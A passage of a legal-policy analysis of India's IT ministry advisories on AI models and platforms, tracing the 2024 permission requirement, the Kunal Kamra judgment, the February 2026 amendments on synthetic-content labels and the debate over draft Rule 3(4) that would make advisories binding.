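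The permission requirement applied to models, not to individual answers. Google had admitted that Gemini was not always reliable, so on a literal reading it needed permission. But Gemini was already on the market, and the ministry did not explain what the requirement meant for existing products. Whether Gemini's answer about Modi was allowed depended instead on the bias clause. The bias could lie in that answer or in the contrast with Gemini's vaguer answer about Trump, and the ministry gave no test for either.

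Google's safest course was to stop Gemini from discussing such subjects. On 12 March 2024 Google announced that it was restricting the election questions Gemini would answer in India, "out of an abundance of caution". This may be a chilling effect, but the evidence is ambiguous because Google had announced a similar policy for the American election the previous December.

### The defence of general wording

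The ministry's best defence is that early rules for a new technology have to be general. Any error rate it had chosen in March 2024 would have been out of date within months, and a precise definition of "AI model" would have encouraged companies to design products that fell outside it. Large platforms also have lawyers and government affairs staff who can ask what a phrase means, and the letter gave a telephone number and an email address for MeitY.

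Indian courts tolerate general words, even in systems of prior approval. In K.A. Abbas v. Union of India (1970), the Supreme Court upheld the censorship of films before release. The censors' guidelines used expressions that were hard to define, but the Court accepted them because ordinary people understood them. However, film censorship rested on a statute and was run by a board, and during the case the government promised time limits and an appeal to an independent tribunal. A company that emailed MeitY in March 2024 had no deadline for an answer and nowhere to appeal. It also had no criteria to argue from, so by asking it would have learned only what an official wanted.

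A later judgment on the IT Rules supports this reply. In April 2023 the government had amended Rule 3(1)(b)(v) to cover information about its own business that a government fact-check unit identified as "fake or false or misleading". Platforms that kept hosting such posts risked losing their safe harbour. The comedian Kunal Kamra challenged the amendment with legal help from IFF, and press associations brought their own petitions. Two judges split on 31 January 2024, a month before the AI advisory. Justice G.S. Patel found the undefined words vague and overbroad. Justice Neela Gokhale thought the words could be given their ordinary dictionary meaning, and that the later notification setting up the unit might define them. She also considered a challenge based on possible abuse premature.

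The tie went to a third judge, A.S. Chandurkar, who agreed with Patel that September, and the Bombay High Court struck down the amendment in *Kunal Kamra v Union of India* (2024). Chandurkar objected that the government had given no guidelines for identifying false or misleading information, which left the matter to the unit's "unguided discretion". He noted that "misleading" in particular could mean many things, and held that the rule's vagueness could have a chilling effect on intermediaries.

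"Unreliable" is no more precise than "misleading", and MeitY would have had just as much freedom in applying it. As the respondent in the case, MeitY knew by 1 March that one High Court judge had already criticised it for leaving terms undefined.

The Solicitor General had told the court that the government would not apply the rule to satire or political comment. Following Shreya Singhal, Chandurkar held that this assurance could not save the rule, because one government's promise does not bind the next. Chandrasekhar's promise to start-ups was weaker still, because he made it on X rather than in court and had left the ministry by mid-June.

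The comparison has limits because the fact-check amendment was a formal rule with a legal consequence. The ministry could say that a court has nothing to strike down in a letter without legal force. This is a problem for Gupta, since the more completely the first objection succeeds, the less legal harm the vague wording can do. The objection to vague wording still holds mainly because companies comply with advisories anyway, and a company unsure what a letter means will tend to restrict itself more than it has to.

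Kamra may not be final either. The government appealed, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but refused to suspend the judgment, according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Agrees To Hear Union's Challenge*. The Wire reports that when the government was asked at that hearing who decides what is fake, it replied that "when we see it, we know it is fake". The appeal was still pending in July, when the government asked the Court to hear it together with the Sahyog cases, according to thetechtrace's *SC stays challenges to Section 79(3)(b) content takedown regime*.

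## The revised advisory and the later plan to make advisories binding

In The Hindu that March, Gupta acknowledged that the revised advisory no longer required permission. But the vague demands remained, and the ministry was still relying on what Gupta called "an illegal administrative practice", which meant instructing companies by letter without legal authority. Gupta also argued that the ministry had changed course because businesses complained, and that it had not corrected its legal mistake.

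### Why the ministry backed down

The changes support Gupta's explanation. The ministry dropped the requirements to seek permission and submit a report, which were the most troublesome demands for companies. It kept the clause on bias and elections, which had a similarly weak legal basis but mainly affected what users could read. If the ministry had been correcting a legal error, it would probably have removed that clause too, or cited a provision that supported it. But legal advice could have led to the same changes, since the permission requirement was also the hardest demand to defend in court.

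The ministry's reason for retreating matters because, if it was only giving way to complaints, it could make the same demand again when the complaints are weaker. Repeating the demand would be harder if the ministry had admitted that it lacked the power to make it.

Others, including Rohit Kumar, a founding partner of the policy consultancy The Quantum Hub, welcomed the reversal. That May, Karthik Nachiappan went further in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, saying the episode showed "the nimbleness and agility" of the government's approach. On this view, the government tried a strict measure, heard the criticism, and returned within two weeks to encouraging AI while guarding against its misuse.

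Nachiappan, a research fellow at the National University of Singapore, also conceded much of the case against the first advisory. He said it was unclear which platforms it covered, what its main terms meant and what would happen to a company that ignored it, and that the government's clarifications "muddied the waters further". He also reported start-ups' warnings that the requirement could kill their ventures and favour bigger firms that could afford to comply, which fits Gupta's explanation.

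Nachiappan cited continued foreign investment as evidence that the approach was working. But the main example, Nvidia's partnerships with the Indian companies Reliance and Tata, dates from September 2023, six months before the reversal, so it cannot show how investors reacted.

Nachiappan was judging the outcome and Gupta the method, so both could be right. The ministry could reverse itself in two weeks because it had acted by letter, without going through the gazette or Parliament, but the same informality had also let it impose the permission requirement overnight.

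### The February 2026 amendments

The ministry later made one of the advisory's demands legally binding. It amended the IT Rules on 10 February 2026, with effect from 20 February (SCC Online, 2026). The amendments cover "synthetically generated information", which includes deepfakes and other AI-generated media, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026).

Visual synthetic content must now carry a prominent and easily noticeable label, and audio must begin with a spoken or similar disclosure. Mondaq, a legal publisher, notes that the ministry first proposed a label covering 10% of the surface area, then replaced it with this looser standard. Intermediaries must also attach traceable metadata to lawful AI-generated content and use technical measures against unlawful content. An intermediary that fails to do so loses its safe harbour, according to *AI Safe Harbour Rules*.

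The amendments largely answer Gupta's question about legal authority for labels on synthetic content. The ministry consulted on a draft, published the duty in the gazette, and must lay it before Parliament. But the amendments aren't retroactive, so they don't show that the ministry could demand such labels in 2024. A court could still find that a rule goes beyond the Act, as the Bombay High Court did with the fact-check amendment.

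The February amendments did not give the ministry's other demands the same legal force. They cover artificial content, whereas the March 2024 clause on unreliable models covered output that might be wrong. A chatbot's mistaken answer about tax law is a problem under that clause even if everyone knows a machine wrote it. The amendments also did not create a general duty to keep AI systems free of bias.

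The amended Rules also require intermediaries to remind users of their terms every three months instead of once a year. This legal duty is still much lighter than the December 2023 letter's request for a reminder at every login.

IFF still objected. NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026) reports that, in its first reaction, IFF said the ministry had added "sweeping new prohibitions" that were not in the consultation draft. This complaint differed from Gupta's in 2024. The ministry had used the right instrument, but IFF thought it had kept the public from commenting on some of the most important parts and had violated users' constitutional rights.

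Under the amendments, platforms also have only three hours to act on takedown notices for unlawful or government-flagged content, down from 36, and sometimes only two hours for intimate images or certain deepfakes, according to ThePrint. A platform can hardly get a considered legal opinion in three hours, so the shorter limit makes it even more likely to comply before checking whether a notice is valid.

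Business pressure was less effective this time. ThePrint reports that at a meeting with the industry, the government refused to soften the amendments. The ministry's top civil servant, IT Secretary S. Krishnan, left early, and a colleague gave a presentation on the Sahyog takedown portal instead. Gupta may be right about why the government retreated in 2024, but that does not mean technology companies usually get their way.

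### Draft Rule 3(4)

On 30 March 2026 the ministry proposed a second set of amendments, which TaxGuru's *Draft amendments to the IT Rules, 2021* (2026) reproduces along with the notice. The proposed Rule 3(4) would require intermediaries to follow any advisory, guideline, direction, clarification, order, operating procedure or code of practice that the ministry issues about the due diligence part of the Rules. Compliance would count as due diligence under section 79, so an intermediary that ignored an advisory could lose its safe harbour.

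The ministry would have to meet four conditions. Each instrument must:

- be in writing;
- state the statutory provision or other legal basis for it;
- state its scope, which intermediaries it applies to and what they have to do;
- be consistent with the IT Act and the Rules.

The instrument must also relate to the "implementation, interpretation or operationalisation" of an existing requirement. This condition is meant to stop the ministry from inventing duties, but the wording is so broad that the ministry could describe almost any new demand as a way of carrying out the duty to make "reasonable efforts".

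SFLC.in (2026), a digital rights group that also wants the draft withdrawn, warns that advisories like the one on AI models would be binding if the ministry issued them after the rule took effect. That is probably true of only some of the March 2024 demands.

| Demand in March 2024 | In the Rules since February 2026? | Could the ministry impose it by advisory under Rule 3(4)? |
|---|---|---|
| Label synthetic content | Yes | Yes, and it could probably add detail |
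| Ensure AI tools permit no unlawful content | Partly, through technical measures | Partly; "ensure" may be inconsistent with a rule that asks for reasonable efforts |
| Label unreliable output | No | Unclear, because no existing duty plainly covers it |
| Permit no bias | No | Doubtful, because there is no general duty on bias to implement |
| Get permission before launch | No | Doubtful, for the same reason |

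The conditions would therefore have helped a company that wanted to resist the permission requirement. The ministry would have had to name a legal basis for the requirement, as Gupta asked Chandrasekhar to do on 4 March 2024. It would also have had to put the exemption for start-ups in the document itself instead of on X.

But the draft does not provide for a judge or other independent body to check that an advisory meets the conditions before it binds. A company could challenge an advisory in a High Court under Article 226 of the Constitution, as the law firm JSA (2026) points out. In the meantime, it would have to comply or risk losing its safe harbour. *From Safe Harbour to Command‑and‑Control* (2026), written by lawyers at King Stubb & Kasiva for TaxGuru, gives the example of a direction that arrives on Monday with a Friday deadline.

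Commentators disagree about how much liability a company would risk. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) says a company would become liable for all the content on its systems. Sarkar, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *CCG NLUD's Written Submission*, describe the loss of immunity as limited to the content concerned. ThePrint's reading is closer to the text of the Rules, which do not limit the loss of safe harbour to particular content. Courts might still prefer the narrower reading, because losing all protection over one missing label would be disproportionate.

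### The ministry's case

The ministry called the amendments "clarificatory and procedural". It said they would improve legal certainty, make its directions easier to enforce and ensure effective oversight of news on platforms. Krishnan defended them on 7 April. According to CIO Insider's *IT Rules Tweaks don't Expand Powers, May Ease Norms* (2026), he said the changes only clarified the law, were unrelated to current takedown orders, and left the ministry bound by its statutory powers.

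The certainty argument has some merit. Companies already treat advisories almost as law, and the proposed conditions would at least force the ministry to state whom each advisory covers and which provision it relies on. Platforms also told Krishnan that they wanted the ministry's guidelines consolidated, and ThePrint's *Meity meets intermediaries, civil society groups on draft IT rule changes* (2026) reports that he called this "a reasonable request". The request suggests that businesses were struggling to keep track of existing instruments, but a single published list would solve that problem without making everything on it binding.

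### IFF's objections

IFF called for the ministry to withdraw the draft. It immediately published an analysis, which NewsClick reprinted in *MeitY Draft Rules an SOS for Digital Rights* (2026). On 6 April it sent the ministry fuller comments, which The Wire summarises in *Neither 'Clarificatory' Nor 'Procedural'* (2026).

IFF first argues that the rule would exceed the government's powers, because section 87 of the IT Act does not let the government make a rule that turns all its future letters into obligations. IFF cites the Kunal Kamra judgment, in which the Bombay High Court found that the fact-check amendment fell outside the rule-making powers the government had relied on. The ministry cites the same two specific powers for its new draft, and one of them concerns the procedure for blocking orders, which has little to do with advisories.

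This is IFF's best argument. The Act appears to require a rule for guidelines under section 79. Rule 3(4) would be such a rule, but it would contain none of the guidelines, which the ministry would issue later in letters. Sarkar and colleagues, at the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi, add that Parliament would lose its oversight because the government would not have to lay the advisories before it.

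The ministry could reply that rules often leave details to officials, and that Rule 6 already lets it extend duties by a written order. It could also distinguish Kamra, because the fact-check unit decided what was false, while an advisory under Rule 3(4) would have to implement a duty already in the Rules. This reply works for minor details, such as the file format for metadata, but is much weaker for anything that changes what a platform must remove or may launch. The Kamra judgment is also under appeal, so IFF may lose its most useful precedent.

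IFF's second argument relies on Shreya Singhal, in which the Supreme Court held that a platform has "actual knowledge" of unlawful content, and so must remove it, only after a court order or a government notification. IFF says Rule 3(4) would lower this threshold by giving advisories and guidelines the same effect. The argument is convincing if the ministry uses an advisory to get particular content removed. It matters less for an advisory about labels or terms of service, because the Court was interpreting section 79's takedown provision, and due diligence is a separate condition.

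Third, IFF objects that the ministry would have to put its instruments in writing but would not have to publish them. It cites the example of 2 January 2026, when the ministry wrote privately to X about its chatbot, Grok, and accused the company of failing in its due diligence. Secrecy also weakens the four conditions, because a user whose post is removed under an unpublished advisory cannot check whether the advisory had a legal basis. The platform can check, but it may prefer to stay on good terms with the ministry rather than challenge the advisory.

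IFF also expects the ministry to satisfy the legal-basis condition with a circular reference to section 79 itself. It compares this to a student who is plainly cheating in an exam but wants to continue because they deny it. The comparison is a little unfair, since an advisory would also have to be consistent with the Act, and a court could check that. But the worry is realistic, because the March 1 advisory already cited the IT Act and Rule 3(1)(b), and neither supported the demand for permission.

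Finally, IFF predicts that platforms would comply too readily and remove lawful speech, because they could lose their safe harbour if they failed to follow any instrument, "however vague". Rule 3(4) would combine the two problems Gupta identified in 2024, because vague wording would be much more dangerous if a platform's immunity depended on following it.

Other groups also opposed the draft. Human Rights Watch (2026) called for its withdrawal, and Global Network Initiative's *GNI Raises Concerns Over India’s Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) said that amendments presented as clarifications made substantive changes. Some of the opposition was to other proposals in the same draft, especially one extending government oversight of news to ordinary users who post about current affairs.

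### Concession or clarification?

If advisories already bound platforms, the ministry would not seem to need Rule 3(4), so the draft can be read as a concession that Gupta was right about the legal force of advisories. The ministry, however, described the draft as clarificatory, which implies that compliance was always part of due diligence and the rule would only spell this out.

The ministry's notice supports the first reading. It calls the changes to the data retention rules a "clarification", but calls Rule 3(4) an "insertion" that mandates compliance. It also says the amendments are meant to make the ministry's directions more enforceable, which would be odd if platforms already had to obey them. Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister, had also said in March 2024 that the AI advisory was not binding.

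Most outside accounts agree that the earlier advisories were not clearly binding. ThePrint observed that no explicit provision had tied advisories to safe harbour, so platforms could contest them or delay compliance without a clear legal consequence. JSA, which discusses the draft as though it were already in force, says that "reputational pressure" has become an express duty. King Stubb & Kasiva are more cautious and place the earlier advisories in a "legally ambiguous parallel space", where companies complied to manage risk.

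Rule 3(4) would require a platform to follow the advisory itself, which is a new obligation, so "clarificatory" is the wrong word for it. In the ministry's defence, governments sometimes write down what they believe the law already is, to avoid arguing about it in court. A judge could also already have treated an advisory as evidence of what diligence requires, but a platform could have rebutted that evidence by showing that it took other sensible precautions.

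The plan to make advisories binding is therefore better read as a concession that they were not already binding, but that concession is narrower than Gupta claimed. It supports the view that companies could legally ignore the March 2024 advisories where these went beyond the existing Rules, but it does not establish that the ministry acted illegally by sending them, because a ministry may give advice that nobody has to take. Gupta's charge of illegality still depends on showing that the advisories worked as orders in practice.

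### Where Rule 3(4) stands

The ministry originally allowed fifteen days for comments. IFF asked on 31 March for fifteen more, and the ministry later moved the deadline from 14 to 29 April. It changed the draft on 21 April and extended the consultation again, to 7 May, according to a submission hosted by Jawaharlal Nehru University (JNU, 2026). The ministry had promised to keep all submissions confidential, which may have encouraged frank comments but makes it hard to know how much support the rule had.

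On 22 August, Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) quoted an official as saying that the ministry might notify Rule 3(4) separately from the rest of the draft. Notification, or publication in the gazette, would make the rule law. As of early December 2026, Rule 3(4) still appears to be a draft, although a notification that attracted little attention is difficult to rule out. Unless the ministry has notified the rule, advisories have the same legal status as in March 2024.

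The ministry has also begun to reconsider safe harbour. In November, Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) reported on proposals that could make platforms liable for content their algorithms promote. SFLC.in (2026), citing the Indian Express, says the discussions also cover advance notice about products. This sounds like a milder version of the 2024 permission requirement, since it involves notice rather than permission, but the talks are at an early stage.

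If Parliament amended the Act to require such notice, Gupta's objection about legal authority would not apply. Rule 3(4) relies on the threat of losing safe harbour, so weakening that protection could also give platforms less reason to obey the rule.

### Advisories since 2024

On 29 December 2025, without waiting for Rule 3(4), the ministry sent platforms another advisory. It told them to review their compliance immediately and act against obscene and other unlawful content or face possible prosecution, according to ThePrint's *Act on obscene, unlawful content or face consequences* (2025). The ministry presented the advisory as a reminder of platforms' duties under section 79, much as it had those of 2023 and 2024.

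Another advisory followed in October 2026, during protests. Business Standard's *Govt asks social media firms to act on unlawful content linked* (2026) says the ministry feared unlawful posts could disturb public order and incite violence. Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026) describes the target as misleading content and says the ministry also asked for labels, added context and campaigns to inform users. The difference matters because a misleading post about a protest is not necessarily unlawful. The ministry did say that any action platforms took had to comply with the Act and the Rules.

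Digital rights groups might like the most recent advisory. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported on 2 December that the ministry had asked platforms to show affected users the government's takedown notices and to explain what action they had taken and what violation the government alleged. IFF had criticised the Sahyog portal for lacking public disclosure, and the advisory would let at least the affected users see what the government had said about their posts. It does not cover blocking orders under section 69A.

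Gupta's objection applies here too, but here the advisory's lack of legal force hurts users. If the advisory is only advice, a platform can withhold the notice, and a user whose post was removed cannot rely on the advisory to demand a copy. The ministry could give users a legal right to see these notices by putting the duty to share them in the IT Rules, as it did with the duty to label synthetic content.
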